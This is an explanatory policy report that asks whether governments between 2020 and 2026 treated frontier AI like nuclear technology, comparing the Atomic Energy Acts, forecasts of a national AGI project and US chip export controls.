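# Whether governments treated frontier AI like nuclear technology between 2020 and 2026

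## The nuclear comparison and the predictions drawn from it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A few private companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, did most of that work in the first half of the 2020s. As their models improved, scientists, executives and politicians increasingly compared AI to nuclear weapons. The United States had built the atomic bomb in a secret wartime programme, the Manhattan Project, and Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which kept the materials and much of the knowledge under state control. If AI was a similar technology, governments would presumably want to own it, keep it secret and decide who could have it.

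Events from 2020 to early December 2026 offer a test of that expectation. People made quite different predictions, so a fair test has to distinguish between them.

### How the comparison spread

The comparison took hold in 2023. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) recounted that leading machine-learning scientists signed a statement putting the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Elon Musk went further and rated AI the greater danger. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested a counterpart to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees power plants. Both proposals draw on civilian nuclear oversight, so supporting them does not imply support for a secret AI project modelled on the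 development of the bomb.

Academics drew on the same history just as loosely. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that take lessons for AI from the nuclear past. She sorted them into four groups: the early years of a transformative technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Some of the works cover the physicist Leó Szilárd's attempts to keep fission research secret before the bomb existed, while others cover liability law for reactor accidents or how inspectors verified arms treaties. Because Hatz included only works that use the nuclear analogy, her count doesn't measure how popular it is compared with other analogies. She judges that nuclear models dominate proposals about catastrophic risk and international security, but notes that the EU's AI Act owes more to product-safety law.

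In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, made the comparison in its *2024 Report to Congress*. The first of the report's 32 recommendations was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone else. The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

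The recommendation was milder than its name. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defense secretary would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which moves an order to the front of a supplier's queue. The recommendation did not include state ownership or secrecy. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had put the idea forward, said in an interview for Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the work would have to be done through contracts with AI companies, and that the Manhattan Project had also been contracts with industry. Private contractors did run its plants, but the government owned the plants and the uranium and plutonium they produced.

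Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, used the same name on February 28, 2025, when he called for a "Manhattan Project 2", according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit*. He was at the Tennessee laboratory, which dates from the original project, with OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman for the launch of an AI session. More than 1,000 Energy Department scientists and OpenAI employees took part, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025). The scientists were trying out commercial models on their research problems, so the government was there as a user of private products.

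By September 2026 Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, could call the comparison "ubiquitous" in government rhetoric, policy debates and the press.

### Declaring a threat

In international relations, securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional state measures become acceptable. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the full theory in 1998 in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. In *Securitization Theory*, Baele and Thomson describe how a "securitizing actor", often a political leader or an agency, tells an audience that an issue endangers the survival of a "referent object", which may be the state, its citizens or a whole civilization. The actor then asks for urgent measures outside normal politics. If the audience refuses, the actor has made only a "securitizing move". E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*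 cites France as a successful case, in which President François Hollande declared the country at war and ordered a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015.

The commission's report fits the first half of this sequence well. The commission (the actor) recommended to Congress (the audience) a crash programme (the measure) to protect American security against China (the referent object). The scientists' extinction statement had a different referent object, humanity as a whole, and named no measure.

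Later scholars objected that the 1998 theory relied too heavily on speeches. Baele and Thomson describe research on everyday "security practices", such as linked databases and new specialist agencies, which can turn an issue into a security matter without a dramatic declaration. A government could likewise reject the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons in public and still impose similar controls on AI through procurement clauses and licensing rules.

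In a nuclear framing, the technology is dangerous whoever holds it, so the state restricts everyone, including its own companies. In an arms-race framing, the danger is that a rival gets there first, so the state wants its own companies to move fast and aims its restrictions at foreigners. The phrase "Manhattan Project" can suggest either framing, because the original project was both a race against Germany and a system of strict control. Wright mixed the two as well. On the same visit, according to WUOT's *We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2* (2025), he talked of winning an "AI arms race" and said the country should not be afraid of consuming energy to do it.

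*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that framing AI as a race makes it harder for governments to control the technology at home. When politicians equate leadership in AI with national security, regulation becomes a question of national survival, and any rule that slows a company is hard to defend. The paper's evidence includes Vice President JD Vance's warning about "hostile foreign adversaries" at the 2025 Paris AI summit and AI companies' use of the same language in their submissions on the federal AI Action Plan. If the argument is right, a government could fully succeed in making AI a national security issue and still end up with less control over its laboratories than it had before.

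Most of the scholars Hatz reviewed think "arms race" is the wrong term for AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology and an arms race is about weapons. They accept the term for military applications.

### Three forecasts

The boldest forecast came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who published the book-length essay *Situational Awareness* on June 4, 2024. In chapter IV, *The Project*, he wrote that "by 27/28 we'll get some form of government AGI project". He pictured the leading laboratories merging more or less voluntarily, Congress appropriating trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers moving to a secure location.

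Aschenbrenner expected the government's response to AI to resemble its response to Covid. In early March 2020 most officials were still relaxed, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved trillions in spending. He predicted that AI capabilities would keep jumping until some frightening event, perhaps an AI hacking critical systems on its own or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the laboratories, changed the mood in Washington "somewhere around 26/27 or so". The state would then step in, he argued, partly because private companies could not protect their model weights (the learned numbers that anyone who steals them can use to run the model) from a determined foreign intelligence service. He also thought officials would not leave what he expected to be the most powerful military technology under the command of a chief executive.

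Aschenbrenner's forecast is hard to assess, partly because he said that the project need not be literal nationalization, in which the state takes ownership of a company or its key assets. It might look like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. A big enough defence contract might then count as fulfilling the forecast, so the merged laboratories, the secure site and the huge public appropriation are better things to check. The forecast is also hard to assess because December 2026 is too early to refute a prediction for 2027 or 2028, though it falls inside the window he gave for the change of mood. The forecast depends on AI progress as well, and Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, criticized that part, arguing that AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

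Proponents of a rival forecast, soft nationalization, offered it as a reply to the Manhattan Project idea. They expected Washington to gain control of the laboratories gradually, through many policy levers, and to take full ownership only as a last resort. They outlined thirteen families of levers, including government oversight of daily operations, vetting of customers and staff, security requirements, limits on publishing research, and share purchases. They thought the pressure would build over roughly two to five years. The forecast's obvious weakness is that nearly any government action would fit one of the thirteen families and so seem to confirm it. It is a meaningful prediction only if it means that the levers will become more numerous and more binding while the companies stay in private hands.

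The third expectation, ordinary regulation, comes from people who doubt that AI belongs in the nuclear category. In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe distinguished "general-purpose technologies" such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer from narrow ones such as nuclear weapons and aircraft carriers, and suggested that the general-purpose kind transforms militaries more profoundly. Jeffrey Ding's later book on great powers, which he discussed on the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy*, plays down the importance of inventing such a technology first. As its subtitle indicates, it emphasizes diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy. A state that took this view would have little reason to lock AI inside a secure facility.

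Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they recommended resilience, which means spreading defences across society so that no single failure is catastrophic. They warned that drastic interventions premised on uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. In a set of slides based on that work, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan said the transformation would take decades.

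These claims are mostly about what governments should do, so they don't by themselves predict what governments will do. Ding complained in an interview with The Wire China that political leaders were fixating on the wrong things in the AI race, which suggests that he did not expect them to follow his theory. Narayanan and Kapoor had become openly worried by May 2026. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* they wrote that policymakers who neglected resilience might "be forced to take extraordinary actions", such as trying to stop the spread of AI models. They thought such measures would be more onerous and less effective than resilience, but could see why a sclerotic federal government might prefer them, since intervening in a few AI companies is easier to justify than intervening in society at large.

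| Forecast | What events should look like | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Government project (Aschenbrenner) | A serious official push for a national project in 2026 or 2027; pooled laboratories, a secure site and vast public funding by the end of 2028 | No such project by the end of 2028 |
| Soft nationalization | More controls on laboratories, and more binding ones, between 2024 and about 2029, with ownership still private | A state takeover, or controls that stay few and voluntary |
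| Ordinary regulation (inferred from Ding, and from Narayanan and Kapoor) | Standards, existing regulators and normal legislation, aimed mostly at uses of AI | Emergency powers, licences to build models, or secrecy imposed on private research |

### Is the comparison any good?

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) makes a strong case against the comparison. It argues that nuclear fission has one overwhelmingly important geopolitical application, the bomb, whereas most uses of AI will be commercial. A bomb also needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and whoever controls those materials can keep everyone else from building one. The nearest equivalent for AI is the advanced chip. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production, but smugglers have moved large numbers of chips into China, rivals can catch up, and better algorithms can partly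 make up for weaker hardware. Finally, having even a crude, old nuclear weapon changes a country's position in the world, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. The commentary therefore recommends standards bodies and existing institutions, with the International Civil Aviation Organization as one model.

The argument about chips is the weakest of these. Supporters of hardware controls, whose work Hatz also covers, reply that chips are physical objects from a highly concentrated supply chain, so governments can control them in a way they can't control data or algorithms. The same researchers concede that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and that model weights released by a company have no nuclear parallel. Gibbons finds the analogy useful for showing the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person, whether a president with launch authority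 or the head of an AI company.

Hatz replies to the critics that an analogy can be useful without close similarity. It can supply concepts, as when Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival states deter one another from a bid for superintelligence by threatening to sabotage it. It can also supply warnings. In 1946 the United States offered, through the Baruch Plan, to put atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union saw the offer as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Drafters of an AI treaty that freezes one country's lead should expect the same reaction. The analogy also makes radical proposals for AI easier to discuss, because serious people once proposed schemes as radical as the Baruch Plan.

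This seems right as a defence of the scholarship, but it supports the forecasts much less. A historian can learn from how two cases differ, but a forecaster who expects governments to repeat themselves needs the new case to resemble the old one in whatever made them act. The critics may have shown that nuclear policy would be a mistake for AI, but that doesn't rule out governments adopting it.

### Why talk is poor evidence

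The commission's proposal already showed that a policy can differ greatly from what its name suggests. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) found a similar gap between language and practice in the United States, the EU and China, which increasingly described AI as a security threat in similar terms while their institutions adopted quite different practices. Counting speeches about Oppenheimer would therefore overstate nuclear-style treatment, and could also miss controls introduced without any speech. Testing the comparison requires checking who owns the laboratories, who may see the research, and who needs a government licence.

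Even a clear change in those things would not show what caused it. Aschenbrenner insisted that his main claim was descriptive, but officials who keep reading that a national project is inevitable may start planning one. Securitization theory in its original form is about this effect, in which words help to create the situation they seem only to describe. A government project in 2028 would fit that explanation, but also the simpler one that the technology left officials no choice. The order of events can help a little to distinguish the two. Controls that closely follow a new and dangerous capability suggest that officials were reacting to the technology, while controls that follow a year of Manhattan Project speeches, with no such trigger, would make the framing a more likely cause.

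## What nuclear-style treatment would have looked like

The United States put atomic energy under government control by law less than eight years after the discovery of nuclear fission. The German radiochemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in December 1938, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events*. Albert Einstein warned President Franklin D. Roosevelt about a possible bomb in August 1939, but Roosevelt did not approve production until January 19, 1942, after the National Academy of Sciences had judged a bomb feasible. That August the Army created the Manhattan Engineer District to build it. The project employed more than 130,000 people, by the National Park Service's count. Its scientists tested a bomb on July 16, 1945, and three weeks later the United States dropped another on Hiroshima. President Harry Truman signed the control law, the Atomic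 Energy Act, on August 1, 1946.

Most of the state control therefore came before the law. The government already owned the plutonium reactors at Hanford and the uranium plants at Oak Ridge when Congress began its debate, much of which was about whether the military or civilians should control them.

### The 1946 Act

The U.S. Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the Manhattan Project's assets to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The president appointed its five full-time members with the Senate's consent. The armed forces kept a liaison committee and could take their objections to the president.

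All "fissionable material", mainly plutonium and enriched uranium, became the commission's property, including any produced later, though laboratories could borrow some. The commission also became the "exclusive owner" of the plants that made the material, except for research facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Companies could run the commission's plants as contractors, under frequent inspection. Congress restricted uranium ore less, letting mining companies own it but requiring a licence to sell it.

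Anyone who wanted to use atomic energy commercially also needed a licence. Before issuing one, the commission had to report on the likely social, political, economic and international effects of the proposed use, and Congress had to have the report for 90 days while in session. Historians at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describe the result as a "virtual Government monopoly".

The Act's most unusual part was its treatment of information. It created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to generate power, except data the commission decided it could safely publish. The definition applies no matter who produced the data, and lawyers call such data "born secret". Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI "Born Secret"?* that ordinary information becomes secret when an official classifies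 it, whereas Restricted Data is secret from the moment of creation, even if a student works it out independently.

Anyone who passed on Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States could be executed or imprisoned for life, if a jury recommended it. Someone who passed it on with only reason to believe that it would injure the country, or help a foreign one, could be imprisoned for ten years. Contractors and licensees could not give an employee access to the data until the FBI had investigated the employee's "character, associations, and loyalty".

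But the category did not cover all of nuclear science. Congress told the commission to encourage the free exchange of ideas outside the category and to distribute enough material for widespread independent research.

Congress also abolished patents for inventions useful only in producing fissionable material or in atomic weapons. It compensated existing patent holders and required inventors to report any new discovery useful in those fields within about 60 days. Patents on civilian uses survived, but the commission could let all its licensees use an important one for a reasonable royalty. Inventors could still receive an award from the commission but not a monopoly, which presumably made private research in the field less attractive.

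The Act also barred exchanging information with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked. According to *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, this shut out even Britain and Canada, which had contributed to the wartime project.

### What private firms got back in 1954

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let private companies own reactors under commercial licences that could last up to 40 years. The people at the controls needed their own licences, and a company under foreign control could not get a reactor licence.

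The government owned the nuclear fuel and leased it to companies, and the president decided how much to release. In February 1956 he made 40,000 kilograms available for reactors at home and abroad, according to the Atomic Energy Commission's *12th report*. If Congress declared a war or national emergency, the commission could take the fuel back or run a private reactor itself, with compensation. Another law allowed private ownership of the fuel only in 1964, according to *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission* (Buck, 1983).

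The 1954 Act also loosened secrecy. It required the commission to review Restricted Data continuously and declassify what it safely could, and it narrowed the ban on patents to inventions useful only in weapons. *Public Law 235* (1951) had already allowed some data to go to other nations. Under the 1954 Act, a friendly government could get fuel, reactors and technical data if it guaranteed not to use them for military purposes or pass them on.

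The "nuclear model" can therefore mean either the government monopoly of 1946 or the 1954 system of private commercialization under a single federal regulator. De La Bruyère (2025), a China specialist at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, offers the 1954 system as a model for AI. In *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, Poneman, a former deputy energy secretary, thinks the Manhattan Project is a poor model because the main actors, investment and intellectual property in AI are private, but he still wants a comprehensive AI law like the 1954 Act. That Act remains the fundamental US law on nuclear materials, according to the NRC's *Governing Legislation*. Altman's proposed counterpart to the NRC would also fit the 1954 system.

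### Eight markers

A test of the Manhattan Project forecasts has to start from the stricter version. Most of the markers come from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and the rest come from what the United States and others later did abroad.

| Marker | Full match for AI | Partial match | No match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State ownership of key materials and plants | The state owns most frontier computing clusters or model weights | It owns a minority of them, or holds company shares with control rights | Companies own them |
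| 2. Automatic secrecy of research | A law makes a category of AI research secret, whoever does it | Officials classify particular private results or restrict who may see them | Companies decide what to publish |
| 3. State-run development programme | The government directs and pays for the leading models | It builds models of its own, but they trail or depend on private ones | It funds research and buys products |
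| 4. Private firms only as contractors | Frontier developers may work only for the state, on its terms | They sell to anyone, but the state can force terms on them | They can refuse government work without penalty |
| 5. Licence before private activity | The law forbids training or releasing a frontier model without a licence | Only some models need approval, or companies need it in practice but not in law | Testing is voluntary, or comes only after release |
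| 6. Supplier controls abroad | The main supplier countries jointly license key inputs for nearly all buyers | One country acts alone, or only against certain buyers | Inputs trade freely |
| 7. Denial even to allies | Close allies get neither the technology nor the knowledge | They get less of it, or get it later or under conditions | They get what domestic customers get |
| 8. Treaty with inspection | A binding treaty lets inspectors into laboratories or data centres | Binding limits without inspection, or inspection without a treaty | Joint statements, summits and voluntary networks |

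The licence is probably the hardest of these to score. In 2026 the Center for American Progress, a think tank, argued that a federal AI framework that officials called voluntary had become a de facto licensing regime. Even if that is right, the match is only partial, because under the 1946 Act using atomic energy without a licence was a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, and unauthorized production of fissionable material by up to five.

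Adding up the matches would be misleading because the markers aren't independent. State ownership, the state programme and the use of contractors all follow from one wartime decision to build the plants at public expense, so they tend to appear or disappear together. Which markers a government matches also matters. A government that matched only on export controls would fit the arms-race framing, because restricting its own laboratories would take ownership, secrecy or licensing.

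US nuclear policy never fully matched all eight criteria at once. In 1947 it would have matched six. It lacked a treaty, because the Soviet Union had opposed the Baruch Plan, and joint supplier controls, which began only with the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the 1970s. By the time the IAEA opened in October 1957, American companies could own reactors and allies could get nuclear fuel. A policy should therefore need no more than six full matches to count as nuclear-style.

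### AI under the 1946 rules

If Congress had passed the 1946 Act for AI, changing only the technical terms, the law would have needed an equivalent of plutonium. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) compares chips to fissile material and algorithmic advances to nuclear science. Model weights seem to resemble plutonium at least as closely as chips do, since both weights and plutonium are valuable products of large, expensive facilities. The choice makes little difference here, because the Act covered the production facilities as well as the material.

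A federal AI commission would have owned every computing cluster able to train a frontier model within a reasonable time. Microsoft, Google and Amazon could have operated the clusters as contractors, and a university could still have owned a small one. Nvidia would have needed a licence to make or sell its AI chips, because the 1946 Act counted any important, specially designed component as a production facility. Washington would have had to buy the clusters from some of the richest companies in the world, whereas in 1946 Congress was mostly transferring plants that the government had already paid for.

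A researcher could have published work on the theory of learning, and probably experiments on small models. But a paper on how to train a frontier model would have been secret from the moment she wrote it until the commission cleared it, whether she worked at OpenAI or at a university. She could have gone to prison for posting frontier weights online. If she had joined the state programme, she might have lived like the staff at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, they lived on site in closed communities and could not communicate with the outside world.

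Courts might have blocked some of this. Mark and Scher call classifying AI research a sound policy, but they expect it to conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. They think judges would presume it unconstitutional unless the government proved a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They also think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not model weights, so a ban on releasing weights would be easier to defend than a ban on publishing papers.

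The government could not have avoided the problem by extending existing nuclear law to AI either. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* lists the Atomic Energy Act among the less promising tools and concludes that robust oversight would almost certainly need new legislation. Zhang and Henderson argue that the Act may already cover a model that reveals how to build a nuclear weapon, but frontier models can do much more than that.

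Hardly anyone could have used a chatbot at first. The 1946 Act's closest equivalent to chatbot access is the distribution of nuclear materials to approved applicants, mainly for research and medicine. A hospital or a physics department might have applied for access and explained what it wanted the model for. The commission would have withdrawn access if the applicant used the model for something else. A commercial product would have had to wait until 90 days after the report to Congress, and customers abroad would have had no access.

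After a reform like that of 1954, a company could have run a licensed chatbot on weights that the government still owned. The public could have bought the chatbot's answers without a licence, much as it bought electricity from a reactor. But it would have waited a long time to do so. Shippingport in Pennsylvania, the first full-scale nuclear power station in the United States, was not complete until late 1957, 19 years after the discovery of fission.

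### When each step would have come

Dating this comparison requires a starting point, which is harder to identify for AI than for nuclear weapons. The Modern War Institute notes that American and British aircraft could collect radioactive samples after the first Soviet test, but there may be no comparable sign when an AI system crosses a critical threshold. Choosing which AI result corresponds to fission, and which event, if any, corresponds to Hiroshima, is a matter of judgement even in hindsight.

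Two starting points for the comparison seem reasonable. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in May 2020, could be the counterpart of fission, because it showed specialists what might be possible. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 could be the counterpart of Hiroshima, because that was when the general public noticed. The table keeps the intervals from the nuclear timeline and changes only the starting date.

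| Nuclear step | Actual date | If GPT-3 was fission | If ChatGPT was Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's letter to the president | August 1939 | January 2021 | November 2016 |
| President approves production | January 1942 | June 2023 | April 2019 |
| Army creates the Manhattan Engineer District | August 1942 | January 2024 | November 2019 |
| Hiroshima | August 1945 | January 2027 | November 2022 |
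| State monopoly becomes law | August 1946 | January 2028 | November 2023 |
| Civilian commission takes over | January 1947 | June 2028 | April 2024 |
| Private reactors allowed | August 1954 | January 2036 | November 2031 |
| International agency opens | October 1957 | March 2039 | January 2035 |
| Private ownership of fuel allowed | August 1964 | January 2046 | November 2041 |

In December 2026, a monopoly law would not be due for another year on the GPT-3 calendar, so its absence means very little. On the ChatGPT calendar, it would be three years late. A defender of the nuclear comparison could also choose a later equivalent of Hiroshima, such as Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of its Claude Mythos model's hacking abilities, which would make the law due in April 2027. Almost any date for a law can fit the nuclear precedent, depending on which AI events one matches to the nuclear ones.

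The state programme is a better test. It would have started in January 2024 on the first calendar, in November 2019 on the second, and in April 2023 if Mythos is treated as the equivalent of Hiroshima. All three dates have passed. The programme might have been secret, as the Manhattan Project was, but one that had absorbed the country's leading laboratories and largest computing clusters would be difficult to hide.

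### One country, mostly at war

This benchmark is limited because it comes from a single country during a world war and the first years of the Cold War. Roosevelt approved production of the bomb six weeks after Pearl Harbor, so the intervals in the table partly reflect the course of the war. Some of the markers may also be common to war economies. The Energy Department's timeline includes two long oil pipelines, the Big Inch and the Little Big Inch, which a private company built during the war and the federal government owned. Few people would take that arrangement as evidence that oil needed a special kind of state control.

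The nuclear arrangements look distinctive because they outlasted the war. Buck notes that when the commission hired corporations to run its plants and laboratories, it carried into peacetime a system the government had previously used only in national emergencies. Ownership, secrecy and licensing also continued after 1945, which makes them better evidence of how the country treated this technology.

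An earlier version of the 1946 bill had a section called "Dissemination of Information", which would have released nuclear information "with the utmost liberality", subject to foreign and domestic policy. According to Wikipedia's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, a section called "Control of Information" had replaced it by the time Truman signed the bill. If the earlier wording had survived, automatic secrecy might not be among the markers of nuclear-style treatment. Congress acknowledged at the start of the Act that nobody could yet determine the effects of civilian atomic energy, and that any law on the subject would need revision from time to time.

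The American record is the right yardstick for people who call for a Manhattan Project for AI, since they chose the comparison. But it is a much poorer guide to how states generally treat dangerous technologies. A government could meet almost none of these markers and still treat frontier AI as far more dangerous than ordinary software.

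## Chip export controls beside nuclear supplier controls

An export control requires a government licence before a good, software or knowledge goes abroad. The United States has controlled exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022. Of all government measures on frontier AI, these rules most resemble nuclear policy, but the right comparison is with the 1970s rather than the Manhattan Project. In 1946 the United States shared its nuclear technology with no other country, so it did not need a system of conditional exports. By the 1970s several countries were selling reactors and fuel equipment, and they needed to agree on terms.

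### What the nuclear suppliers agreed

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, bars members from exporting nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to make it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless IAEA safeguards apply. Safeguards are the agency's accounting rules and inspections. The treaty did not list the equipment, so in 1971 a group of exporting countries began to write a list. The group became known as the Zangger Committee, after its Swiss chairman, Claude Zangger, and published the list in 1974. It became known as the "trigger list" because exporting anything on it triggers the requirement for safeguards.

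In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. India had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and neither had France, a major exporter, so rules for treaty members alone left large gaps. Seven supplier countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and France, began meeting in London in 1975 and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Under guidelines published in 1978, members would sell items on the group's own trigger list only if the buyer accepted safeguards on them, guarded them properly and promised not to use them for explosives. In 1992, after inspectors had uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, the group made safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities a condition of supply. It also added a second list for dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses.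 The group now has 48 member governments, including Russia and China, and decides by consensus.

IAEA safeguards depend on accounting for nuclear material, which the agency measures in "significant quantities". A significant quantity is roughly the amount at which the agency can no longer rule out a bomb. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg for the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For each plant, inspectors take the opening stock, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with what is there. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can measure it only to within 1%, a discrepancy of 80 kg may be only measurement error, even though it equals ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore use seals and cameras as well.

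### Which chips count as advanced

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issues US export licences, released its first AI chip rule on October 7, 2022. It covered exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. It also applied to chips made abroad with American technology. Without that provision, the rule would have achieved little, because TSMC makes Nvidia's best chips in Taiwan.

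BIS defined "advanced" chips using a score that it later named total processing performance (TPP). The score is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, above the licence threshold of 4,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but the score is the same (624 × 8 = 4,992), so a company can't change it by quoting speeds for shorter numbers. The score also excludes gains from skipping zeros, a shortcut that doubles some of the speeds Nvidia advertises.

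| Chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | TPP score | Compared with 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | About half |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 4% above |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 3.3 times |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,912 | 4.4 times |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 | 36,000 | 7.5 times |

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia used this loophole to develop the A800 and H800 and sell them legally to China. These chips calculated as fast as the A100 and H100 but had slower connections.

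A year later BIS dropped the connection test. The new rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), took effect on November 17, 2023. Its stated aim was to further restrict technology that China could use to modernize its military. It added a lower band of controlled chips, starting at a score of 2,400, and a test of performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The density test was meant to catch companies that might sell many small chips in place of one large one. Nvidia then designed the H20, which was legal by a small margin on both tests. It scores 2,368, and its density is about 2.9, below the 3.2 at which a chip with that score would have needed a licence.

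The 2023 rule also required a licence for subsidiaries in places such as Singapore or Dubai if their parent company was based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. According to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026), BIS repeated this requirement in guidance on May 31, 2026, because exporters had become unsure whether it still applied.

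### The Dutch and the Japanese

The United States could not control chip manufacturing on its own. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and Japanese companies lead in several other steps. The three governments reached an understanding early in 2023. That July, Japan began requiring licences to export 23 types of chip-making equipment, with simpler procedures for 42 friendly countries. In September, the Netherlands began requiring licences to export ASML's more advanced "immersion" machines anywhere outside the EU. It had kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019.

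Neither government named China in its rules or adopted a common list with the United States, and the differences between their lists caused friction. In October 2023 the United States claimed authority over exports of two older models of ASML machine to certain Chinese factories. The Dutch government took over licensing of those models in September 2024.

In December 2024 the United States extended its controls to more chip-making equipment and to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, through BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule covered equipment that foreign companies made abroad, but it exempted exports from Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls. This is about as close as chip policy has come to a suppliers' group. Governments coordinate through parallel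 national rules, and the United States threatens to extend its jurisdiction over other countries' companies if those countries' controls fall behind its own.

### A worldwide system that never started

In its last days the Biden administration tried to impose much broader controls. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published on January 15, 2025, would have required a licence to send advanced chips to almost any country, with exceptions that depended on the destination. Eighteen close allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy almost freely. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, could expect a refusal. Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, faced a national cap.

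The cap for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100 chips. A government could double its cap by signing an agreement with the United States on security and export controls. Data-centre companies could also apply for approved status. According to *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, companies from the United States and certain allied and partner countries could get a single authorization for data centres worldwide, except in embargoed countries, while other companies could get one for specified locations.

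The framework also created the first US export control on model weights. It covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a scale that only the largest developers could afford. It exempted weights already available for anyone to download, presumably because requiring a licence could not undo their release.

No AI policy has come closer to nuclear supplier controls than the framework, which applied to nearly every country, offered supply in return for security commitments, and measured a country's holdings against a fixed quantity. BIS would have counted chips to keep a country's holdings under the 790 million TPP cap, whereas the IAEA counts nuclear material to find out whether any is missing. The framework also differed from nuclear supplier controls in that a single government would have run it, and several of the countries under the cap were American allies.

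The Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, two days before companies would have had to comply. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts that industry and allied governments had both protested. BIS did not rescind the regulations until eighteen months later, in November 2026. The rule that rescinded them also removed model weights from the standing list of controlled items, although a June 2026 order had dealt with two particular models.

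### Licences for a share of the revenue

The Trump administration's policy towards China changed direction several times. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China after all. The H20 was under the limit for processing speed, so the administration cited the chip's memory and connection speeds instead. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes how it relented three months later. In August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the top Democrat on the House China committee, objected that export controls "aren't bargaining chips, and they're not casino chips either".

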